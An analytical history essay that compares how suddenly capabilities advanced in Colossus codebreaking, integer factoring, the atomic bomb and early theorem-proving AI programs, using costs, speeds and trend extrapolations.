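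Working on two wheels also makes the search much smaller. The five chi wheels have about 22 million combined starting positions, but the first two have only 41 × 31 = 1,271. Once codebreakers had set those two, they used similar tests to set the other three.

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who had taught Turing, once estimated that the calculations for a long message might take several hundred years by hand. That seems too pessimistic, because the research section found the wheel settings for two or three messages this way without a machine. Comparing 6,000 characters at all 1,271 settings of the two wheels takes 7.6 million comparisons. The section could reduce this to roughly 240,000 steps by taking each of the second wheel's 31 positions in turn, sorting the results into 41 columns, and testing every position of the first wheel against the column totals. That was still far too many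 for daily use, and Newman proposed doing the counting electronically.

### From Heath Robinson to Colossus

Newman's first machine began operating in June 1943. Its users called it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated contraptions. It read two loops of punched paper tape side by side, one with the message and the other with the wheel patterns. The loops differed in length, so each pass compared the message with the wheel patterns from a new starting position.

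The machine proved that the method worked, but its tapes stretched, tore and slipped out of step, and its counters sometimes gave different answers to the same problem. Michie and Good report a general belief that mistakes on the tapes caused most of the early failures. Staff later made every tape twice and compared the copies.

Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office research station in London, proposed generating the wheel patterns inside the machine with electronic valves (vacuum tubes), so that it would only have to read the message tape. Most people at Bletchley doubted that a machine with well over a thousand valves could run reliably. Flowers had found in his telephone work before the war that valves rarely failed if they were left on. Newman ordered a dozen more two-tape machines, and Flowers built Colossus largely on his own initiative, with his director's support. It reached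 Bletchley on 18 January 1944 and attacked its first message on 5 February.

Colossus 2 followed on 1 June. It still read 5,000 characters a second, but could test five positions of one wheel during each pass of the tape. The table shows how long each machine would have spent reading a 6,000-character message to test the first two chi wheels.

| Machine | One pass of the tape | Passes needed | Reading time |
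| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heath Robinson | 3 seconds | 1,271 | 64 minutes |
| Colossus 1 | 1.2 seconds | 1,271 | 25 minutes |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 seconds | 279 | 5.6 minutes |

A full fivefold gain would have cut the last figure to 5.1 minutes, but Priestley and Haigh (2019) point out in *Colossus* that 41 is not a multiple of five. Going through the 41-position wheel takes nine passes, and the last tests only one new position, so the real gain is 4.55 times. The often-quoted speed of 25,000 characters a second for Colossus 2 comes from counting each character five times.

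Heath Robinson's speed is less certain. Copeland gives a maximum of 2,000 characters a second, as do Priestley and Haigh. Tony Sale, who led the rebuilding of a Colossus in the 1990s, put it at 1,000, which would double the reading time to over two hours.

Besides running the tapes, Heath Robinson's operators had to prepare a new tape whenever the wheel patterns changed, and often had to recopy the message at a different length for a new test. On Colossus they moved pins and switches instead. Colossus could also use the known positions of some wheels to help find the others. One common test used the first two chi wheels to find the fourth and fifth. Priestley and Haigh calculate that this test would have required a wheel tape of 760,058 characters on Heath Robinson.

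### How much more the codebreakers read

According to *The titans who won key battle* (Erskine, 2006), the British intercepted almost 168,000 Tunny transmissions from November 1942 onwards. These yielded 13,500 decrypts containing 63 million characters. More than 70 percent of the decrypts came after June 1944, when at least three Colossi were in service.

That means the codebreakers produced an average of at least 900 decrypts a month in the last ten months of the war in Europe, compared with about 200 a month over the previous twenty months. The Colossi do not account for all of this increase.

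Newman's section grew from 18 staff in April 1943 to 93 a year later and 325 in April 1945, most of them young women from the naval service. Three months after it began work, the section was finding the chi settings of two or three messages a week. In the last week of March 1945 it found the settings of 358. That was about 140 times as many messages with 18 times as many staff, so output per person rose about eightfold. The machines were probably the main reason, along with better methods and more accurate tapes. But the effects of machines and staff cannot be fully separated, because neither the ten Colossi nor the new staff could have done much without the other. These staff figures also exclude the Post Office engineers who built the Colossi elsewhere and the 600 or more people at Knockholt in Kent who intercepted the messages and punched the tapes.

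German procedure could also raise or lower the codebreakers' output. Early in 1943 the link between Rome and Tunis began using a device that made the key depend partly on the plaintext. Two messages that started from the same position then soon had different keys, which made depths impossible to read. But one error in reception garbled everything that followed, and the Germans gave the device up. Their operators in Tunisia, short of time and with many messages to send, then transmitted most of them in depth without resetting the wheels. That May the hand codebreakers deciphered over 1.4 million characters, a total that neither they nor the machines matched until March 1944.

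In December 1943 the device came back on nearly all links, and the hand codebreakers lost their main source of messages. Colossus therefore arrived during a slump. Copeland says it immediately doubled the codebreakers' output, but that output had been low. Bletchley had also begun to recover before Colossus was in action. In January 1944 the codebreakers worked out that month's chi patterns for the Berlin–Rome link within a fortnight.

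The strongest evidence of the Colossi's value comes from the summer of 1944, when the Germans started changing the wheel patterns every day. Working out one set of patterns now let the codebreakers read only a day of traffic on a link, instead of a month. Hand methods could not keep up. But two members of Newman's section, Donald Michie and Jack Good, had already found a way to recover the patterns using Colossus, and Flowers had added a special panel for this to Colossus 2. The codebreakers produced more in August, the first month of daily changes on every link, than in any earlier month, and their output kept rising.

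Better machines did not always produce more important intelligence. In April 1943, before Heath Robinson was working, the British intercepted a German assessment of Soviet strength around Kursk. It showed that the Germans planned a pincer attack, and the British gave Stalin a disguised version more than two months before the battle. In 1944, Tunny decrypts confirmed that German commanders believed the Allied deception about where the Allies would invade France.

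### Where there was a jump

The clearest sudden change was in the speed of testing wheel settings. A job that had taken people many days took Heath Robinson about an hour, and Colossus 2 cut that to under six minutes within a year. But Tutte's method was only seven months old when Heath Robinson started, and nobody had been improving the speed of hand calculation in the meantime. Without an earlier trend, the jump can't be meaningfully expressed as a number of years of progress at the previous rate.

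Few earlier machines can be compared with Colossus by the number of valves working together, and the size of the apparent jump depends on which ones are included. Charles Wynn-Williams, who designed Heath Robinson's counters, used three or four valves in his first electronic counters in 1931. Heath Robinson contained no more than a couple of dozen, and Colossus 1 had about 1,600. This put Colossus about 25 years ahead of an exponential trend through the two earlier machines. But in 1942 John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had finished an electronic calculator in Iowa with around 300 valves. If that calculator replaces Heath Robinson as the previous record, the jump shrinks to about two years. Flowers had also built telephone equipment with more than 3,000 valves in the 1930s, although only three or four of them worked together on each line.

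Output looks more gradual than either. In early 1944 it was recovering to a level that people had already reached by hand, and it later grew over many months as machines and staff arrived.

### Was Colossus a programmable computer?

Priestley and Haigh concluded that Colossus was not programmable, although they had expected to show how its users programmed it when they set out to write the manual it never had. Users could choose which wheels to move, which combinations of symbols to count and which totals to print. But they could not change the order of operations or have the machine use a count to decide what to do next. Colossus always read a character, tested it, updated its counters and moved on. When the tape ended, it printed any high totals and shifted the wheels.

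Copeland is more generous, calling Colossus the first large-scale electronic computer. He groups it with ENIAC, the American machine completed at the end of 1945, because operators set up both by changing plugs and switches. Flowers thought Colossus was "much more of a computer than ENIAC" because it had more elaborate facilities for logic.

This disagreement is partly about what "programmable" means, so it is more useful to ask what else Colossus could have done. It could count, and so add clumsily, but it had no practical way to subtract. Jack Good recalled that a colleague had almost got it to multiply in base ten, but the calculation could not finish between two ticks of the machine's clock. Priestley and Haigh could not work out how this would have been done. They found a way to multiply two small numbers, up to 41 and 31, by filling two wheels with the right number of 1s and running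 a tape exactly 1,271 characters long, but this would have been less practical than using a desk calculator.

Colossus's electronic wheels also had the same lengths as the Lorenz machine's wheels, and users could not change them, so against another cipher Colossus was little more than a Heath Robinson with one tape missing. After the war, British codebreakers kept more of the two-tape machines than Colossi, and even ordered new ones. This is good evidence for Priestley and Haigh's view, because these users knew both machines well. However, Good later used a Colossus for a job that the American National Security Agency had planned to build a new machine for, though the details remain secret. Colossus was therefore at most a small advance in the versatility of computing machines.

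### What secrecy did

After Germany surrendered, Churchill ordered the Colossi destroyed. Two survived at the codebreakers' new headquarters, where they checked random characters for use as cipher keys and helped train staff. The last one stopped running around 1960. Flowers could not tell anyone what he had built, even when he heard people praise ENIAC.

The British government released photographs of Colossus in 1975 and later let Flowers describe the hardware of the first machine, but not its purpose. American documents made that purpose public in 1996, and the full wartime report came out only in 2000. As a result, for decades most historians of computing began their accounts with ENIAC.

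Colossus still influenced later computers through the people who had seen it. In 1936 Turing had described a universal machine that could carry out any calculation by following instructions in its memory. Colossus had no such memory, but it showed him and Newman that thousands of valves could work reliably together. In 1945 Turing designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory. Newman set up a laboratory in Manchester, which received racks of parts from the dismantled Colossi. In June 1948 his team ran the first program on an electronic computer that stored its instructions in memory.

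Copeland thinks computing might have developed rather differently if the Colossi had passed to a scientific laboratory in 1945. Priestley and Haigh give good reason to doubt that the machines themselves would have been much use there. The greater loss was probably the knowledge that large electronic machines worked, but engineers elsewhere soon learned this when the Americans announced ENIAC in February 1946.

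### Factoring, a gradual case

Much of today's encryption depends on a problem that is easy to state but hard to solve, so progress on it is easier to measure. The RSA system is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product forms part of its public key. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. The largest that anyone had factored grew from 100 decimal digits that year to 155 in 1999, 200 in 2005, 232 in 2009 and 250 in 2020, or about five digits a year. Among these records, the step to 200 digits gained the most on a straight-line trend, roughly three years' worth of progress.

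These gains came from faster computers, more computers working together, and refinements to one main algorithm, the number field sieve. RSA-2048, a common key size, has 617 digits. At five digits a year, ordinary computers would not factor a number that long until the 2090s.

A large quantum computer could make it possible to factor 2048-bit RSA integers much sooner, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one large enough, but researchers can estimate how many physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) it would need, most of them to correct errors. A 2012 estimate was about a billion. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits*, reduced it by a factor of 50. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced it by another factor of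 20 without assuming better hardware. He used approximate arithmetic, packed idle qubits more densely, and found a more efficient way to prepare the special quantum states that the calculation uses up.

The estimate had already been falling steeply before this twentyfold reduction. At the exponential rate between 2012 and 2019, a reduction of that size would have taken a little over five years, and it took six. Gidney's calculation also runs for up to a week instead of eight hours. Twenty million qubits for eight hours makes 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week makes 168 million, so most of the gain disappears when measured in qubit-hours.

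*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster and colleagues, 2026) has since lowered the estimate to below 100,000 qubits. It uses more compact error-correcting codes, which are harder to build because they require connections between qubits that are not next to each other. This tenfold reduction came three or four years ahead of the trend since 2012, which is too little to count as a jump.

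## The atomic bomb and the Manhattan Project

While Bletchley Park was installing its Colossi, the United States was running a far larger secret project to make an atomic bomb. The first one exploded in a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the next month two more destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Unlike Colossus, the bomb can be compared with a clear earlier trend, because people had been making explosives for over a thousand years. For its weight, it was more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best earlier explosives. On other metrics the jump is smaller or absent, and researchers disagree about why no weaker version came first.

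### Fission and critical mass

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons that bind atoms together. Nuclear fission splits the nucleus at the centre of an atom, where much stronger forces operate. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms). A molecule of TNT weighs nearly the same as a uranium atom and releases about 11 electronvolts. Kilogram for kilogram, complete fission would release about 18 million times as much energy as TNT.

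A neutron, one of the uncharged particles in the nucleus, can cause fission, and each fission releases two or three more neutrons on average. If enough of these split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. Its growth depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another:

fissions in round *n* = *k*ⁿ × fissions at the start

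If each fission causes an average of *k* = 0.9 further fissions, one fission leads to about ten in total before the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, the 67th round has more than 10²⁰ fissions. Even at 1.1, the number per round passes 10²⁰ in under 500 rounds. A small change in *k* around 1 can therefore determine whether the reaction releases almost no energy or an enormous amount.

The size of the lump matters because neutrons escape through its surface. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so too many neutrons leave before they hit a nucleus. The critical mass is the amount of material at which *k* reaches 1, and it varies with the material, its shape and its surroundings. Because of this threshold, someone with half the necessary material cannot make a bomb at all, even a weaker one.

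### From fission to a plausible bomb

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium without realising it. They thought they had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize partly for this. Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered in December 1938 that the uranium was splitting, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that after news of fission spread, three other physicists had the same idea within about a week of one another. In April 1939 a group in Paris published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible.

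Physicists still did not know whether anyone could build a bomb. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many of the neutrons. The two are chemically identical, so separating them takes a great deal of work. The critical mass was also extremely uncertain. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a member of the Paris circle, published an estimate of 44 tons. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said that making a bomb would require turning the United States into one huge factory.

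In February 1940 Frisch, by then a refugee in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen with a large piece of nearly pure uranium-235. They estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams and wrote a secret memorandum for the British government. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* predicted an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They thought recent research had safely established most of the physics, and gave the critical size as the only uncertainty. They said they could not reliably estimate the cost of separating the uranium, but called it "certainly not prohibitive".

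Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value of the critical mass as about 46 kilograms, nearly 80 times Frisch and Peierls's figure. They had overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235. The mistake may have helped their case, because it made a bomb look much cheaper. But they were right that the critical mass was far smaller than Perrin had estimated, as 46 kilograms is about a thousandth of his figure.

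The British committee that followed up the memorandum reported in July 1941. It predicted an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT, about a quarter of what the Hiroshima bomb produced. Its cost estimates were much less accurate. It expected a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year to cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. The running cost per bomb was about 70 times the committee's figure.

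The Americans were slow to react. Albert Einstein had signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the danger in August 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up had little money and achieved little. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, the physicist who had hired Frisch, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and he and Ernest Lawrence, an American physicist, persuaded Washington to act. General Leslie Groves took charge of the programme in September 1942. According to Ord, it had spent $15 million in the previous three years and spent $1.8 billion in the next three.

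### From the first reactor to the Trinity test

In December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. A reactor holds *k* at 1, so the reaction continues at a steady rate. This one used natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. Until then scientists had not been sure whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. British and German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and given up on it, and the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

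Fission did have a feeble first version as a source of energy, but it was a reactor rather than an explosive. The first reactor released too little energy for any practical use.

Reactors also turn uranium-238 into plutonium, an element that American chemists first isolated early in 1941. Plutonium undergoes fission much as uranium-235 does, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium without the enormous labour that separating uranium-235 requires. Nobody knew which material would be ready first, so the project pursued both. It built plants to separate uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, reactors to make plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and a laboratory to design the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

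The uranium bomb was fairly easy to design once the material existed. Plutonium from reactors, however, contained an impurity that could start the chain reaction too early and waste most of the energy, so a plutonium bomb needed a much more difficult design. The scientists discovered this only after they had committed to plutonium. Ord thinks they might have abandoned plutonium if they had known sooner, even though it turned out to be the cheaper route.

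In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans, which could spread around the world. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that this could not happen, but because of wartime secrecy no outsider checked the calculations.

The Trinity test in July 1945 showed that the plutonium design worked. The uranium bomb exploded for the first time over Hiroshima on 6 August, and a second plutonium bomb exploded over Nagasaki three days later. The timing was remarkably close for two such different methods. Ord thinks this was partly due to good forecasting and partly due to a budget large enough to speed up whichever method fell behind.

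### What the project cost

By the end of August 1945 the American programme had spent $1.83 billion, about three-quarters of one percent of a year's national output. At its peak in 1944 it used about 0.4 percent of national output. The workforce reached a little over 125,000 in June 1944, about one in 500 American workers, and about half a million people worked on the project at some point. The total cost was enormous for a single weapon but equalled only about nine days of American wartime military spending.

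Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945.

| Item | Cost in dollars of the time | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, mostly for uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, for plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, for bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
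| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

The two production sites took about 84 percent of the money. Los Alamos and the rest of the research took under 8 percent, though this understates how hard the science was, because good physicists were scarce but cost little to employ. About two-thirds of the total was spent on building facilities rather than running them.

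Some of the expense came from haste. Oak Ridge ran several methods of separating uranium in parallel, in case any of them failed. The project also gave up on centrifuges, which small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made work after the war. Ord estimates that centrifuges are about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, so the bomb might have cost much less if the Americans had been willing to wait.

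### How large the jump was

Explosives are usually compared by their relative effectiveness factor, the weight of TNT that has the same effect as one unit of weight of the explosive. Grace reports that this factor rose from around 0.5 for early gunpowder to around 2 for the best chemical explosives over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons had a factor of about 4,500.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures this as a jump of about 7,000 years on an exponential trend. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The factor rose from 0.5 to 2 between about the year 800 and 1942, so it doubled about every 570 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take about eleven more doublings, or about 6,400 years. The remaining difference probably comes from rounding.

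The jump is large under any plausible choice of trend. AI Impacts still gets more than 3,000 years of progress if it leaves out gunpowder or assumes a straight line. On the rounded figures, 3,000 years is far too low for the straight line, because a gain of 1.5 units in 1,140 years implies that reaching 4,500 would take more than three million years.

The factor of 4,500 is based on the weight of the whole Nagasaki bomb, Fat Man, while the figures for chemical explosives leave out the casing. Ord compares the materials alone and puts plutonium at about two million times the best earlier explosive, which would be a jump of about 12,000 years.

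Other countries caught up much faster than one might expect from these numbers. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans, and historians often estimate that spying saved it one or two years. It took ten times as long for anyone to build a longer ship than the *Great Eastern*, although that ship was a far smaller jump over the earlier trend. The bomb's jump equals so many years of earlier progress because chemical explosives had been improving so slowly, and the new trend after fission had little to do with the old one. Other governments also now knew that a bomb was possible, which had been one of the most valuable secrets.

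### Explosive power per dollar

The evidence on cost is weaker but shows no sign of a similar jump. AI Impacts compares the cost, in 2014 dollars, of the energy in one ton of TNT from several sources.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more plutonium bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average for the first nine bombs, including development | $111,000 |
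| A planned programme of 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The cost figure for one more plutonium bomb comes from an anecdote. Before the Nagasaki mission, an admiral asked the pilot if he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot answered, "About $25 million." The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate are a generation too old and cover only the explosive, though the rest of a conventional bomb may have cost more. AI Impacts also has no long record of prices, so it can't measure a jump on this metric even if there was one.

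Uranium bombs look even more expensive. Ord estimates that each one required $97 million in running costs alone, for an explosion equal to about 13,000 tons of TNT. With the same adjustment for inflation, this is about $100,000 a ton, or ten times the price of TNT. Ord concludes that there was no discontinuity in explosive power per dollar, but he relies on Grace's earlier research for AI Impacts, so this is not independent confirmation. It seems safer to say that the first bombs were probably no cheaper than conventional explosives of the same power, and that later ones became much cheaper.

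Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers and rejects a theory that would predict this result. According to the theory, if every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, people will start each one when it first becomes worthwhile, so nothing will suddenly become a great bargain. A new technology could still be suddenly much better if it were also very expensive. The bomb seems to fit this pattern, but a few years earlier most physicists did not think a bomb was possible, so no government had been waiting for the price to fall.

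She also points out that energy per dollar doesn't quite measure what an air force wants. One aircraft could deliver an atomic bomb, while causing the same destruction with ordinary bombs took a large fleet, whose planes and crews seem to have cost far more than its bombs. The full cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

### One bomb and two hundred planes

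The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American study of the air war, estimated that causing the same damage and casualties at Hiroshima with conventional bombs would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of bombs, more than half of them incendiaries. It estimated 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons for Nagasaki.

Both loads are much smaller than the energy of the atomic bombs, which Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) puts at 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT. One large explosion wastes much of its energy on a centre that it has already flattened. As a rule of thumb, the area that a blast destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy:

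area destroyed ∝ energy^(2/3)

By this rule, a 15,000-ton explosion would destroy about the same area as 600 separate one-ton explosions. The Survey's figure for Hiroshima is higher, probably because many bombs in a real raid miss or fall on ground that others have already hit, and because the Survey counted fires and casualties as well as blast.

For its weight, Fat Man did roughly 250 times as much damage as ordinary bombs would have done, rather than thousands of times as much. If destructiveness had been improving as slowly as explosive power, this jump would still equal several thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

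The atomic bomb hardly increased the number of people killed in a single raid. According to Ord, the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 100,000 people in a day. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 at once and 140,000 within five months, and the death toll at Nagasaki was about 60 percent of Hiroshima's. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) puts the total weight of bombs dropped on Japan's home islands at 160,800 tons, about 77 times what it estimated a conventional raid would need to match Hiroshima. By August 1945 the Americans could already destroy cities, but the bomb let them do it with one plane. Its effect on morale was also out of proportion to its share of the deaths.

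### Why no weak bomb came first

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) starts with the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. In the list Grace uses, the most energetic chemical fuel is hydrogen, which stores 142 megajoules per kilogram. The least energetic nuclear fuel is tritium, which stores about 4,000 times as much, and there is nothing in between.

But a better energy source does not have to bring a sudden jump. Jet cars raised the land speed record in small steps, and the first nuclear weapons could have used fission so inefficiently that they were no better than TNT. Grace thinks critical mass ruled this out, because less than a critical mass of material would not explode at all. In her view, even if people had known about fission for centuries and worked on it a little every year, they would have gone straight from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

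A commenter replied that weak nuclear explosions are possible. The Davy Crockett, a later American weapon, had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT, and a bomb that goes off badly can also release far less energy than intended. Perhaps no one set off a weak nuclear explosion before 1945 because fissile material was scarce, a full-sized bomb was not much harder to make, and the military had no use for a weak one.

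The Davy Crockett is a less damaging example than it first seems, because it weighed only a few tens of kilograms and so was still hundreds of times as powerful as TNT for its weight. A bomb with the same ten-ton yield that weighed as much as Fat Man, nearly five tons, would only have matched the best chemical explosives.

Physics did not make a jump strictly unavoidable, but almost any working atomic bomb would have caused one. Chemical explosives had been doubling in power every 570 years, so a century of progress added only about 13 percent. Fat Man could have been nearly 2,000 times weaker and still have counted as a large discontinuity.

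Rick Korzekwa, another AI Impacts researcher, puts more weight on the project's circumstances. He thinks the first version of a major invention is nearly always so poor that it has little practical value, and calls the first nuclear weapon the clearest exception he knows. Engineers usually start with the easiest device that demonstrates the principle, then make it useful. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, and had extremely little material, so its scientists solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. Without these constraints, he thinks, they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. He expects it would have been much larger and heavier than the real bombs, rather than much less powerful.

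One critic objected that the hardest part was getting enough fissile material, and that once the project had it, a deliberately weak bomb was neither practical nor desirable. Later designers had to do a lot of research to bring yields down towards those of conventional bombs. Another critic pointed out that the Hiroshima bomb was a crude and inefficient first version, yet still far more powerful than any conventional bomb.

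Korzekwa agreed that this was a fair point, but replied that the Hiroshima bomb used roughly a billion dollars' worth of uranium, which gave its designers a strong reason to avoid trial and error. He compared it with the laser, whose advantage over earlier light sources is at least as large as the bomb's over chemical explosives. The first useful laser was about as simple as the Hiroshima bomb, but the first laser ever built was not much use, because building another was cheap and nobody needed the first to be good.

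The comparison with lasers is good evidence that a large physical advantage does not by itself produce a useful first version. But the project's spending suggests that Korzekwa and his critics disagree less than they seem to. The production sites received 84 percent of the money and Los Alamos 4 percent, so a cruder design would have saved little unless it also needed much less fissile material, and critical mass limited how much that amount could be reduced. The material was scarce partly for physical reasons, because uranium-235 is rare and hard to separate. Urgency clearly raised the cost and brought the date forward. Secrecy seems the weakest explanation, because it could have hidden a feeble prototype from the public in 1945 but probably not from historians since then.

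Explosives improved very slowly until the United States spent a fortune on them, and then they improved enormously. If Grace is right about critical mass, a smaller budget would have produced about as large a jump, only later. She suggests that the spending and the jump may still be connected. Someone who would probably choose a small tube of toothpaste may reasonably buy a bucket if it is sold only by the bucket. Similarly, if the only bombs available are very powerful, a government has to spend a lot or do without, and in wartime it will also pay extra for speed. The discovery of fission a few months before the largest war in history would still be a coincidence.

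### Predicting the bomb from physics

Some of Korzekwa's critics rejected any comparison of the bomb with earlier trends. One argued that energy per dollar had been picked as a metric to fit a story of gradual progress. This critic thought the important fact was that nuclear explosives were possible and were about a million times as energetic as chemical ones. Measurements of atomic masses would have revealed this, but nobody could have learned it by extrapolating from gunpowder and TNT.

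The calculation is short. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, the pieces together weigh about 0.215 atomic mass units less than the nucleus and neutron did before. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² gives about 931 million electronvolts for each unit of mass lost:

0.215 × 931 million ≈ 200 million electronvolts

Frisch and Peierls's forecast was far better than one based on the trend in chemical explosives, which in 1940 implied an improvement of about 0.6 percent over the next five years. They predicted a bomb equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, or about 1,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was eight or nine times as powerful, but their estimate correctly implied that a single bomb could destroy the centre of a city.

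Even after the war, physicists could not make exact predictions. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of five million tons of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute almost nothing. Physics was also a poor guide to cost, as the British estimates of 1941 showed.

Physicists could calculate from atomic masses how much energy splitting a heavy nucleus would release, but they could not tell from the masses that a neutron could split one, or when a bomb would become possible. In the mid-1930s Szilard already understood what a chain reaction could do and was running experiments to find a material that would sustain one. He had little chance of success because nobody yet knew that uranium could split.

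## Early artificial intelligence programs, 1955 to 1970

About ten years after the first atomic bombs, a few researchers began writing programs for tasks that seemed to need intelligence, such as proving theorems, playing board games and answering questions in English. Unlike explosives, artificial intelligence had no long record of progress or physical theory to base predictions on, so people judged the programs by their demonstrations. Several demonstrations looked like sudden breakthroughs, but the programs either lost to stronger opponents or could do little beyond the kind of problem demonstrated.

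### The Logic Theorist

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* describes it as arguably the first artificial intelligence program. It looked for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

The program dealt only with the propositional calculus, the simplest part of logic, which covers how words such as "not", "or" and "implies" combine whole statements. Whitehead and Russell start from five axioms and derive theorems by a few rules. One rule allows any statement to replace a letter in a theorem. Another, called detachment, allows B to be concluded from A and "A implies B".

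Applying the rules to the axioms in every possible way would eventually produce every theorem, but nearly all of them would be irrelevant to the one wanted. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm and estimated that it would need thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from its goal. It looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" in which B could match the goal, and then tried to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it could also start from a known theorem "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C".

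Theorem 2.45 states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false:

not-(P or Q) implies not-P

A backward search can prove it in two steps.

1. Theorem 2.16 is "(A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A)". Its second half matches the goal if A is P and B is "P or Q". By detachment, it is now enough to prove "P implies (P or Q)".
2. That statement is theorem 2.2, which is already known, so the search is over.

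At each step of a proof search, many known theorems might help, and each one tried can lead to new subproblems. The Logic Theorist therefore skipped theorems whose shape was too different from the goal's. Rules of thumb like this, called heuristics, usually shorten a search but can make it miss a proof.

The program ran on JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation in California, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book. Theorem 2.45 took 12 minutes. In most of the 14 failures, the program ran out of time or memory. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was new, and more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. The three men wrote a short article that listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish it. Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010) quotes Russell's reply to Simon from a biography. Russell was "delighted to know that Principia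 Mathematica can now be done by machinery" and wished that he and Whitehead had known before they spent ten years doing it by hand.

The Logic Theorist failed to prove more than a quarter of the theorems on an elementary list. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* is therefore too generous when it claims that the program could prove theorems as well as a talented mathematician.

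### Wang's systematic method

Hao Wang, a logician who taught at Oxford, learned to program at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, in the summer of 1958 and wrote a theorem prover there. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) describes the program. It took the goal apart, one logical word at a time, until only single letters were left, rather than looking for earlier theorems that might help.

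Each line of its proofs has a left side and a right side. A line is valid if at least one statement on the right is true whenever every statement on the left is true. The proof of Theorem 2.45 takes three steps.

| Step | Left side | Right side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | not-(P or Q) | not-P |
| 1 | nothing | not-P, (P or Q) |
| 2 | P | (P or Q) |
| 3 | P | P, Q |

Steps 1 and 2 each remove a "not" by moving the statement after it to the other side. Step 3 splits "P or Q" into its parts. P is now on both sides, so the line must be valid, which proves the theorem. If no letter were on both sides, making every letter on the left true and every letter on the right false would give a counterexample. Given enough time, the program therefore always finds either a proof or a disproof.

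Hao Wang's program proved all of the theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia Mathematica*, about 220 in total, in 37 minutes on an IBM 704. Most of this time was spent reading in the theorems and printing the proofs, and the calculation took less than three minutes. The 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had used took less than five minutes.

| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
| --- | --- | --- |
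| Computer | JOHNNIAC | IBM 704 |
| Proved from the list of 52 | 38 | 52 |
| Theorem 2.45 | 12 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | No proof after 23 minutes | About 6 seconds |

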